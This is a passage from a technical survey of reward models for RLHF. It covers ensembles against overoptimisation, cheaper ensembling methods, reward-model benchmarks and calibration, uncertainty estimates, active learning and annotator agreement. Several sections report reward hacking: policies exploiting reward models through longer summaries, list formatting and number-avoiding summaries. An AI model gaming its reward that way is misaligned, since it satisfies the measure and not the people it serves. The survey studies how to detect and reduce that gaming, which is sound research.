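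Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the responses of policies trained against an ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds. On the assistant task, about 8% of both chosen and rejected responses in the preference data were in list format. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50% of the policy's responses were. In summarisation, average length doubled, as did the longest sequence of characters shared with the source text. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training made both differences much larger. The policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which leave less room for factual errors.

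The members of an ensemble tend to disagree where the data are ambiguous, but they can all make the same error when extrapolating far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves into these distant regions, where low disagreement no longer indicates that the scores are reliable.

The evidence is stronger for length than for lists. All five members pushed summaries towards greater length, while only three pushed the share of lists to about 50%. The team showed these results only for the mean rule. A minimum or variance rule might therefore have reduced the lists, but the members disagreed too little about length for it to help much there.

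### Why the two verdicts differ

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and, with a small KL penalty, prevent it in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Both teams found that ensembles outperformed single models, and both saw overoptimisation return in reinforcement learning when the KL penalty was too weak.

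The difference comes partly from the labels. Flipping a quarter of them at random favours no particular kind of response, so the resulting errors probably vary a good deal between training runs, and an ensemble can reduce them. Human labels, however, contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which every model in the ensemble learns and may exaggerate in the same way.

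The results also depend on how failure is defined. Coste and colleagues considered a policy overoptimised if its gold score fell, so any flaw that the gold model liked counted as quality. Their sample answers show how much this measure can miss. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with the variance rule named the right one but placed it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south. The ensemble still helped, because the policy trained against a single reward model repeated itself until it ran out of space. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for specific changes in the responses, which allowed them to find flaws that their scoring models had missed.

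The teams also trained their policies differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score over 3,000 training steps, and found no decline in the score when they extended one experiment to 10,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty. They argue that a policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its KL divergence, so tracking a single run can miss some of the exploitation.

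Coste and colleagues' results are good evidence that conservative rules remove errors specific to one training run. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are more informative about errors that come from the human data or from tendencies common to all the models, though their study too relied on models to measure win rates. Both studies are from 2023 and used reward models of at most 3 billion parameters, so neither shows how often much larger models share errors.

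### Cheaper ensembles and what they give up

Scoring responses with a full ensemble takes several times as much compute as using a single model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that an ensemble of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models took about four times as long as a single model, both to train and to score a batch of responses. The developer must also keep every member in memory during reinforcement learning. Other methods reduce compute and memory use by sharing some or all parameters between members, but this limits how much the members' errors can differ.

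One method uses a single network, called a backbone, with several scoring layers, or heads. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, fitted three linear heads to one 1.3-billion-parameter model and took the lowest of the three scores. The policy reached gold scores similar to those from three separate models, and the reward model needed one pass through the data instead of three. Each head computes a weighted sum of the same features, so if the backbone represents a bad response the same way as a good one, every head scores them equally and no rule for combining the scores can detect the error.

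The separate models in this test also shared their pretraining, so the result doesn't show that several heads can match an ensemble whose members have different pretraining seeds. Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable gap between ensembles of three and four members, but Ahmed and colleagues cited that work as finding no benefit beyond three, and chose three for that reason.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a middle option between training separate heads and training separate models. It freezes the pretrained network and learns a small correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to about 66,000. An ensemble can therefore store one copy of the large network and a small set of corrections for each member. However, all the members remain close to the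 same starting point.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ensemble members which differed only in their random starting values gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the members were too similar. They stacked the members' LoRA corrections in one matrix and added a term to the loss that raises the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which pushes the corrections towards linear independence. However, members with different parameters can still make the same errors, and the term cannot supply the variety that would have come from pretraining. According to Fu and Xue, an earlier comparison by another team found that LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than separate linear heads did.

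Another option is to give each LoRA member its own uncertainty estimate. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes how to replace a member's single score with a normal distribution and subtract a penalty for the distribution's spread, with or without an ensemble.

Weight averaging reduces the ensemble to one model. In WARM (weight averaged reward models), which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer trains several reward models under different conditions and averages their parameters. If the members' parameters are close together, the score changes almost linearly between them, so the averaged model's score is close to the average of the members' scores. WARM therefore approximates the mean rule while running only one model per response. However, the developer can no longer measure disagreement between members, and so cannot take a minimum or penalise variance.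 The members must also share their pretraining, because the parameters of separately pretrained networks do not correspond to one another. This means WARM cannot combine models with different pretraining, the kind of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

Fu and Xue's own method, first released in December 2025, takes merging further. They start from one fine-tuned language model and copy the feed-forward part of its layers into eight "experts". One expert is always active, and a router selects two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training this model on comparisons, they merge the experts into a single ordinary reward model by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The always-active expert has a weight of 0.75, and the method uses 1,000 of the training comparisons to learn how to divide the remaining 0.25 among the other seven. The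 merged model scores responses as fast as an ordinary one but takes about twice as long to train.

In PPO runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, policies trained with four or six routed experts generally reached higher gold scores than those trained with WARM or with four-model ensembles using the mean, minimum or variance rule. Their gold scores still fell after peaking. When GPT-4.1 nano compared the final policies' answers, the six-expert policy won 22% of comparisons against the mean-ensemble policy, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The four-expert policy won 11.8% and lost 17.1%.

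The test has two weaknesses. The gold model was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. The baselines were also weak: on a standard set of comparisons about helpfulness, the ordinary reward model agreed with the annotators only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The ensembles reached about 55% and the best merged model 57.6%. These results suggest that merging can match a small ensemble with much less computation, but they give little indication of how it would perform with an accurate reward model. All eight experts also start as copies of the same model, so the method cannot correct errors already present in that model.

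*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) instead builds uncertainty from ensembles or prompted language models directly into the training of the policy. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the weight of a reward when either an ensemble or a group of annotators disagrees about it, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. Her experiments used grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated annotators and no language models. The method relies on the expected error being small wherever disagreement is small. Response C and the long summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments are counterexamples.

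### Can a conservative start make later hacking worse?

Developers sometimes train a policy offline, on a fixed set of comparisons, and then continue online, scoring fresh responses with a reward model. Keeping the policy close to its reference model in the offline stage is another kind of caution. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, a June 2026 workshop paper, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues claim to have found that this caution makes the policy more likely to exploit the reward model later, contrary to the usual view.

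Researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO, setting β, the coefficient that ties the policy to its reference, to 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then optimised each version against the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models on school mathematics problems, and measured true quality by the accuracy of the final answers. They rescaled reward and accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted accuracy from reward. The sum of the positive gaps, their measure of hacking damage, was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.0 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

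"Conservative" here means a high β in DPO. The ensemble used the mean rule throughout, so the experiment provides no evidence against the minimum or the variance penalty.

It is also weak evidence for its own claim. Three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order one time in six by chance, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The KL penalty in the online stage was proportional to the same β, so the results don't separate the effects of the two stages. The damage measure is also doubtful. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests that it was calculated by dividing by a first accuracy measurement at or near zero. A negative gap means that accuracy had grown by more than the reward, and the measure leaves out negative gaps, so this run's low damage score may be an artefact.

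Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also has problems. They argue that a high β narrows the range of responses, which then fall outside the reward models' training data. But they measured almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's output is, at all three values of β (0.81 to 0.82), and the responses at high β were slightly closer to the training data. They also state in the main text that entropy falls as β rises, but derive the reverse in the appendix. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but the reason is unclear. A fair test would hold the online penalty fixed, try more values of β and repeat every run with several seeds.

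## Testing a reward model's accuracy and confidence

Conservative ensembles lower a response's score when the reward models disagree about it, which helps only if disagreement is a sign that the score is wrong. Developers can check this before they train a policy, along with two simpler properties, accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people chose. Calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Developers can also check whether the model's uncertainty rises where it has little data. A reward model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. It may rank nearly every pair correctly and still be far too confident, or it may predict choices between English poems with the right probabilities and be just as confident about Welsh poems, on which it has little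 data.

### How benchmarks score accuracy

*RewardBench* (2024) became the most widely used test of reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the chosen response the higher score, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pairs in the original RewardBench with a choice among four responses, only one of which is correct, so guessing earns 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users of language models, and the team checked that none overlapped with twenty common tests of finished policies. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The format alone could account for much of the drop. A model that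 ranks the correct response above any one wrong response 90% of the time would rank it first only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

RewardBench 2 identifies most of its "correct" responses by checking them rather than by asking annotators to vote. For an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks whether the response complies. For factual questions, two language models must agree on which responses contain errors. For maths problems, the benchmark combines majority voting among sampled answers with a manual check of every item. Malik and colleagues preferred these methods because people's choices are subjective. The benchmark therefore measures whether a reward model recognises correct answers more than whether it predicts what people choose, so a score of 84% on it isn't comparable with the roughly 70% accuracy that Ouyang and colleagues and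 Eisenstein and colleagues reported on human comparisons.

One of the six domains, Ties, tests the sizes of the gaps between scores. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer, and the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one should exceed the spread among the right answers. Suppose red scores 2.1, green 1.9, violet 1.7 and brown 1.0. The model passes, because the right answers differ by at most 0.4 and brown is 0.7 below the lowest of them. Training on these scores favours right answers over wrong ones more strongly than it favours one right answer over another, but it can still make one right answer far more likely than the rest. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised objective from the first section would multiply the odds of red over violet by e⁴, or about 55.

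The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The table shows some of Malik and colleagues' results as of April 2026.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | Claude Opus 4 (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
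| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The judges are language models that rate or choose responses in writing. The top model, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, beats far larger judges on average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by 12 points in maths. The top model scores close to the maximum on Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic. The two general-purpose judges date from 2025, so the table doesn't show how the strongest current models would do.

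Scores depend heavily on the test. In a June comparison, *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that the same Skywork model scored 84.1 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, 92.8 on RM-Bench and 80.0 on JudgeBench. Top scores on RM-Bench are close to the maximum. In September, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduced scores for a version of the Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs, which reached 96.0 overall and 93.5 on the hardest pairs. An earlier Skywork model of the same size had scored 49.3 on those pairs, about the same as guessing.

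Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models to find out what raises the score. The starting model mattered a great deal. For example, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was already good at maths beat 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama at maths. Eight of the eighteen best reward models had trained for two passes over the data, although developers usually stop after one to avoid overfitting.

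### From benchmark score to trained policy

Developers use benchmarks to avoid training a policy with every candidate reward model, so a benchmark score needs to predict how good the resulting policy will be. Scores on the original RewardBench stopped predicting this once reward models had improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores produced worse policies. One possible reason is that developers had tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found slight evidence of this tuning, as scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models the team had trained itself and had not tuned to either version.

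RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from one 8-billion-parameter policy and used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring response. The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on these tests was 0.87. The factuality domain had the highest correlation. Because the reward models ranged from poor to excellent, the correlation is less informative about how to choose among the best few, which is where the original benchmark failed.

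Benchmark scores are much less closely linked to results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a DPO model trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3. PPO reached roughly the DPO level with every suitable reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, so a gap of nearly 19 points made little difference. They took the best checkpoint from each run, so their averages leave out any later decline from overoptimisation, which a more accurate reward model might have delayed.

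How closely the reward model matched the policy mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different branch of the Llama family or had learned from prompts unlike those in the PPO run. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores brought no improvement. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not eliminate the gap. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's base model, instead of downloading the reward model.

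### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough for reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Reward variance measures this spread. It is the variance of the scores over responses the policy samples for a prompt, and it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent samples.

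Take a policy that writes response A half the time and response B the other half, and suppose A is truly better. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, another 0.9 and 0.1. Both have perfect accuracy. If θ is the parameter that controls the log-odds of A over B, and p is the probability of A, the slope of the expected score with respect to θ is

p(1 − p) · (r(A) − r(B)).

This is 0.005 for the first reward model and 0.2 for the second, so the second moves the policy 40 times faster at the start. The reward variances are 0.0001 and 0.16.

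In this example the developer could remove the difference by multiplying the first model's scores by 40. Developers commonly rescale scores to a standard spread for this reason. Rescaling fails when the spread comes from responses that the policy never writes. If the first reward model also gives gibberish a score of −1, its scores look well spread over a mixed set of responses but are still almost equal for the two that the policy writes.

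Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this lower bound by ten. When a policy computes its probabilities with a softmax, as language models do, a small reward variance means a small gradient. The new step in the proof is to show that the higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

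A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly compared with another that misranks almost every pair of responses. This can happen because the theorem's accuracy measure counts all pairs equally, including the many made up of responses that the policy is very unlikely to write. A reward model could misrank nearly all of those and still separate the few responses that the policy is likely to write. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with one adjustable number for each response. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some experiments, training on a proxy reward with higher variance led to better policies than training on the true reward.

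The theory fits Malik and colleagues' results in two ways. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so reward variance has no effect on it, and accuracy should predict best-of-n results better than PPO results. The same reward model can also have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, which may be part of why training with a mismatched reward model worked so badly. High variance is not always good, however, because it speeds up optimisation of whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates.

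### Calibration and how to measure it

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into bins by their predicted probability, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. For each bin m, let n_m be the number of predictions, p_m their average predicted probability and f_m the share that came true. With n predictions in total,

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |f_m − p_m|.

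Suppose a reward model predicts a probability of 0.9 for its preferred response in 100 pairs, and annotators agree with it on 75 of them. The gap between accuracy and confidence in this bin is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15. If the test has 1,000 pairs and the bins containing the other 900 have no gap, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.015.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score difference of log 9, or about 2.2, and a probability of 0.75 to a difference of log 3, or about 1.1. Halving the scores would therefore correct this bin without changing the order of any two responses. The overconfidence doesn't affect accuracy, but it can affect a policy trained with the KL-penalised objective. The solution of that objective depends on r/β, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, and the policy moves further from its reference than the annotators'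 agreement justifies.

A reward model can have a low ECE without being useful. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has an ECE of zero if the tester counts each pair in both orders, yet it can't tell good responses from bad. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If the model predicts 0.75 for 50 coding pairs that it gets right 90% of the time and for 50 poetry pairs that it gets right 60% of the time, the bin shows no gap, even though the model is underconfident on coding and overconfident on poetry.

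In May 2026, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out the Ties domain, which allows several correct answers. They turned the four scores for each prompt into probabilities of being the best response with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options:

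P(i is best) = e^r(i) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4)).

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. (The formula in their appendix omits the exponentials, so it gives valid probabilities only if r is an already exponentiated score.) They then pooled all four predictions from every prompt, sorted them into ten bins of equal width and calculated the ECE.

Models with a low ECE also tended to have high accuracy. Of the quantities that Thies and colleagues compared with the ECE ranking, the overall leaderboard score matched it best, though not perfectly. Among individual domains, the link was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for maths and precise instructions. They suggest that confidence can follow quality in Focus and Safety because quality there varies by degrees, whereas a single mistake makes a maths answer wrong.

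Part of this link between accuracy and ECE may be arithmetic. Suppose a reward model's scores are so far apart that it always gives its top-scored response a probability near 1 and the other three near 0. If its accuracy is a, the top-scored responses make up a quarter of the predictions, and their predicted probability differs from how often they are correct by about 1 − a. For the other three quarters, the difference is about (1 − a)/3, because one of those three responses is correct whenever the top-scored one is wrong. The ECE is then about (1 − a)/2, which is 0.08 for an accuracy of 84% and 0.20 for 60%. Ranking very confident models by ECE therefore gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and calibration adds information mainly for models that sometimes give less extreme probabilities.

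These probabilities also describe how often a reward model identifies a response that the benchmark's makers marked as correct. Matching how annotators' opinions are split is a separate task, and a model could succeed at only one of the two. Thies and colleagues do not establish how miscalibration affects policy training.

### Four ways to estimate ignorance

To show where it lacks data, a reward model needs an estimate u of its epistemic uncertainty about each score r. *RewardUQ* uses u to build an interval from r − c·u to r + c·u, where c sets the width. For two responses, the largest and smallest score differences their intervals allow give bounds on the probability that the first is chosen over the second.

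Suppose poem A scores 1.2 and poem B 0.5, with uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.3, and c = 1. The intervals run from 1.0 to 1.4 and from 0.2 to 0.8, so they don't overlap and the prediction counts as confident. The probability that an annotator chooses A lies between σ(0.2) = 0.55 and σ(1.2) = 0.77. If both poems were in Welsh and each had an uncertainty of 0.6, the intervals would overlap and the bounds would widen to 0.38 and 0.87, but the single best prediction would still be 0.67.

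The researchers compared four ways of producing r and u.

The ensemble that needs the least compute trains 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model. Each has two layers and turns the language model's internal features into a score. The mean of the 20 scores is r and their standard deviation is u. All 20 networks learn from the same comparisons and could converge on the same answer, so a penalty keeps each one close to its own random starting values. The loss also includes Eisenstein and colleagues' centring term.

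A LoRA ensemble trains eight sets of low-rank corrections to the language model, each with its own scoring layer, and calculates r and u in the same way. Because the corrections apply to every layer, the members can differ in their features as well as in how they weight them.

Dropout at prediction time needs only one trained model. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's internal features, and developers normally use it only during training. Here it stays on while the model scores each response 20 times, with a different selection switched off each time. The variation between the scores provides u. In *RewardUQ* the model is a policy trained with DPO, and the score is the reward that DPO derives from the policy's probabilities. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, note that earlier work has questioned how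 well dropout approximates real uncertainty.

The Bayesian linear head calculates u from a formula. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of features z, and the score is a weighted sum, r = θᵀz. Before seeing any data, the method assumes that the weights θ follow a normal distribution centred on zero. After training, it approximates what the comparisons leave uncertain about θ with another normal distribution, whose inverse covariance is

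H = Σ (z_w − z_l)(z_w − z_l)ᵀ + λI,

where the sum runs over all comparisons, z_w and z_l are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the initial assumption. The uncertainty of a score is then

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Suppose the two features are the quality of English verse and the quality of Welsh verse. The data contain 99 comparisons that differ by 1 in the first feature and none that differ in the second. With λ = 1, H is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. An English poem with z = (1, 0) has u = √(1/100) = 0.1, and a Welsh one with z = (0, 1) has u = 1.

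The full derivation gives more weight in H to comparisons that are hard for the model to predict. *RewardUQ* drops these weights to save computation, so H depends only on which features the comparisons covered, not on which response the annotators chose. As a result, u would be the same even if half of the 99 annotators had contradicted the other half.

### What RewardUQ found

The team used the four methods to train reward models on three sets of comparisons, each containing 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, and tested them on the original RewardBench. The starting models were either general-purpose Qwen 3 models or Skywork reward models, which are built on Qwen 3 and had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

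A ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. Let T and F be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of confident ones among them. The score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

If a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and is confident in 40 of those answers and in 4 of the 20 wrong ones, its score is 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37. A model that is never confident scores zero.

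The Bayesian linear head performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by language models. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for these two methods, which keep the language model frozen. They did very well when they started from a Skywork reward model, but with a general-purpose model they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adjust their features during training. The ranking score improved less and less as models got larger, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. The expected calibration error usually stayed below 0.1 for all four methods.

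The Skywork models' advantage may be partly an artefact of the test, because there are signs that developers had tuned reward models to the original RewardBench. Using a frozen Skywork model also limits what u can show, because H includes only the new comparisons, not the 26 million pairs that shaped the model's features or any mistakes those pairs introduced. A small u means that the new data cover the response's features, but those features may still be misleading.

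*RewardUQ* deliberately omits reinforcement learning, to measure the uncertainty estimates without the complications of PPO or DPO. Its results can help a developer choose a method for ordinary comparisons, but they don't show which method would best resist a policy that is optimising against it.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Uncertainty estimates can also reduce the cost of labelling through active learning. The developer starts with a large pool of unlabelled pairs, uses the current reward model to find the most informative one, asks an annotator to judge it, updates the model and repeats.

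The most informative pair is often not the one whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Zhou and Biyik use a rule known as information gain, which is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual models:

gain = H(average of pᵢ) − average of H(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that model i gives to response A, and H here is the entropy of a yes/no event, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at certainty. With two models:

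| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Mild disagreement | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.15 bits |
| Strong disagreement | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |

The first and third pairs have the same average prediction. The developer would learn almost nothing about which model is right from a label for the first pair, since both models predict an even split, but a label for the third would be strong evidence against one of them. A simpler rule is to pick the pair on which the models' predicted choices vary most. Christiano and colleagues used a rule of this kind in 2017.

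The number of labels that active selection can save depends on how unevenly the existing data cover the pool. In the example with English and Welsh poems, three comparisons that differ by 1 in the Welsh feature would raise its entry in H from 1 to 4 and halve u from 1 to 0.5. If only one pair in a hundred concerns Welsh poetry, a developer who picks pairs at random needs about 300 labels to get those three, whereas active selection needs only three labels, or 99% fewer. Active selection would save nothing if all pairs in the pool resembled one another. Halving u for English poems would take 300 more comparisons under either approach.

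Those figures are invented to show the mechanism, and the measured evidence is less direct. Zhou and Biyik tested active selection on simulated control tasks, where the compared items are stretches of movement. Their method tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of the reward model's parameters and updates it after each label, whereas an ensemble retrains every member on all the data so far. Their method needed no more labels than four other ways of estimating uncertainty, sometimes needed fewer, and ran much faster. Because the study compares these methods with each other on tasks far from language, it doesn't show how much labelling active selection would save a chatbot developer. *RewardUQ* gives cheaper labelling as a reason to estimate uncertainty, but its experiments don't include active learning.

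Two practical problems could reduce the savings for language models. Gleave and Irving found that ensemble disagreement was only weakly related to error, so selecting pairs by disagreement may often give annotators pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Developers also buy labels in batches. If they choose 100 pairs before updating the model, the rule may select 100 pairs of Welsh poems when three would have been enough, unless it also accounts for overlap within the batch.

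### Why confidence on familiar data says little about optimised outputs

A calibration test measures how well a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy on the test responses. Optimising a policy against the reward model selects for responses that the model overrates, which makes the model's uncertainty estimates unreliable even when the policy produces no new kinds of response.

In the earlier example, quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. A developer who knows the size of the errors can put an interval of ±2 around each score, and it will contain the true quality of about 95% of responses. Suppose the developer then draws 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its expected score is about 4.6, of which 2.3 is error, and its true quality falls below the interval about 65% of the time. Halving every score before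 drawing the interval would solve the problem, but only because quality and error have equal variances here, and in practice nobody knows the right factor.

Reinforcement learning also changes the responses that the reward model scores. RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 language models and some written by people, none of which was optimised against the reward model under test. Razin and colleagues point out that a reward model scores only the current policy's outputs during training, so its accuracy on other responses may be misleading. For instance, Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models had nearly equal held-out accuracy but disagreed about selected responses.

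With a linear head, a policy can move far outside the training data without a large enough uncertainty penalty to discourage it. Suppose one feature measures length, annotators slightly preferred longer answers, and the model has learned a weight of 0.5 for that feature from 99 comparisons. A response of length t then has a score r of 0.5t and an uncertainty u of 0.1t. Even the cautious score r − 2u is 0.3t, so it keeps rising as the response gets longer. The model assumes that the effect of length is linear, and u measures only the uncertainty about its slope. It doesn't account for the possibility that the effect is nonlinear, as it would be if readers eventually tire of longer answers.

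To check whether a reward model's confidence estimates stay reliable during training, a developer has to draw responses from the policy at several stages, ask people to compare them, and calculate accuracy and calibration error separately for each stage. Collecting these labels would cost more than using a public benchmark, and the next round of training would make them out of date.

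## How often annotators disagree, and why

Two annotators who compare the same two responses typically agree 60 to 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. A calibration test can show whether a reward model predicts these splits correctly, but not why annotators disagree. One of them may have made a mistake, they may have no settled preference, or they may want different things. Developers should correct mistakes, but if they treat a real difference in preferences as a mistake, they train the policy to please only one side.

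### Agreement in the early datasets

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues hired annotators to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The annotators agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another about as often, 73% of the time. Their agreement was about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when one came from a person and the other from a simpler model. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Either the discussion resolved many of the differences or some researchers gave way.

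Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the annotators who labelled their training data. A separate group, hired without the screening test, reached 77.3%, so screening doesn't explain the agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and their crowdworkers. The researchers had largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction-following, reports average agreement of 67.0% for human annotators, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

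Different patterns of disagreement can produce the same average agreement rate. Suppose that, for every pair of responses, 83% of people would choose the same one. Two random annotators would then agree 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 72% of the time. They would also agree 72% of the time if opinion were unanimous on 44% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 56%.

Collecting three labels per pair helps distinguish these patterns. If every pair split annotators 83–17, the majority of three would match another person's choice about 78% of the time. If all the disagreement came from evenly split pairs, the figure would stay at 72%, because the majority on such a pair is random. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. For most of their pairs, therefore, most annotators probably preferred the same option and a minority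 disagreed. The figures don't show whether the minority were careless or had different tastes.

### What Cohen's κ adds

A raw percentage depends on how many options annotators have and how often they use each one. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce if each annotator kept to their usual mix of answers. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

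*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project by Ziegler and colleagues in which people picked the best of four responses. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so κ is 0.35/0.75, or 0.47. Stiennon and colleagues reported 73% agreement between researchers choosing from two options, which gives a κ of 0.23/0.5, or 0.46. The two groups of researchers were therefore about equally consistent, despite the 13-point difference in raw agreement. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators matched the researchers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task, which gives a κ of 0.17 or 0.28.

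Correcting for chance agreement also matters when annotators choose one answer much more often than another. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of models trained on openly available instruction data, pairs of annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a response was acceptable, but only 72% of the time on which of two responses was better. If annotators judged 80% of the responses acceptable, chance would give 68% agreement on acceptability, and κ would be 0.50, not far above the roughly 0.44 for comparisons.

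When annotators also report how strongly they prefer a response, researchers often use a weighted κ, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. On a five-point scale from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better", a disagreement between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" counts as 4, and one between the two ends of the scale counts as 16. The weighted κ is one minus the ratio of the observed total to the total expected by chance.

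### Diverging preferences in two datasets

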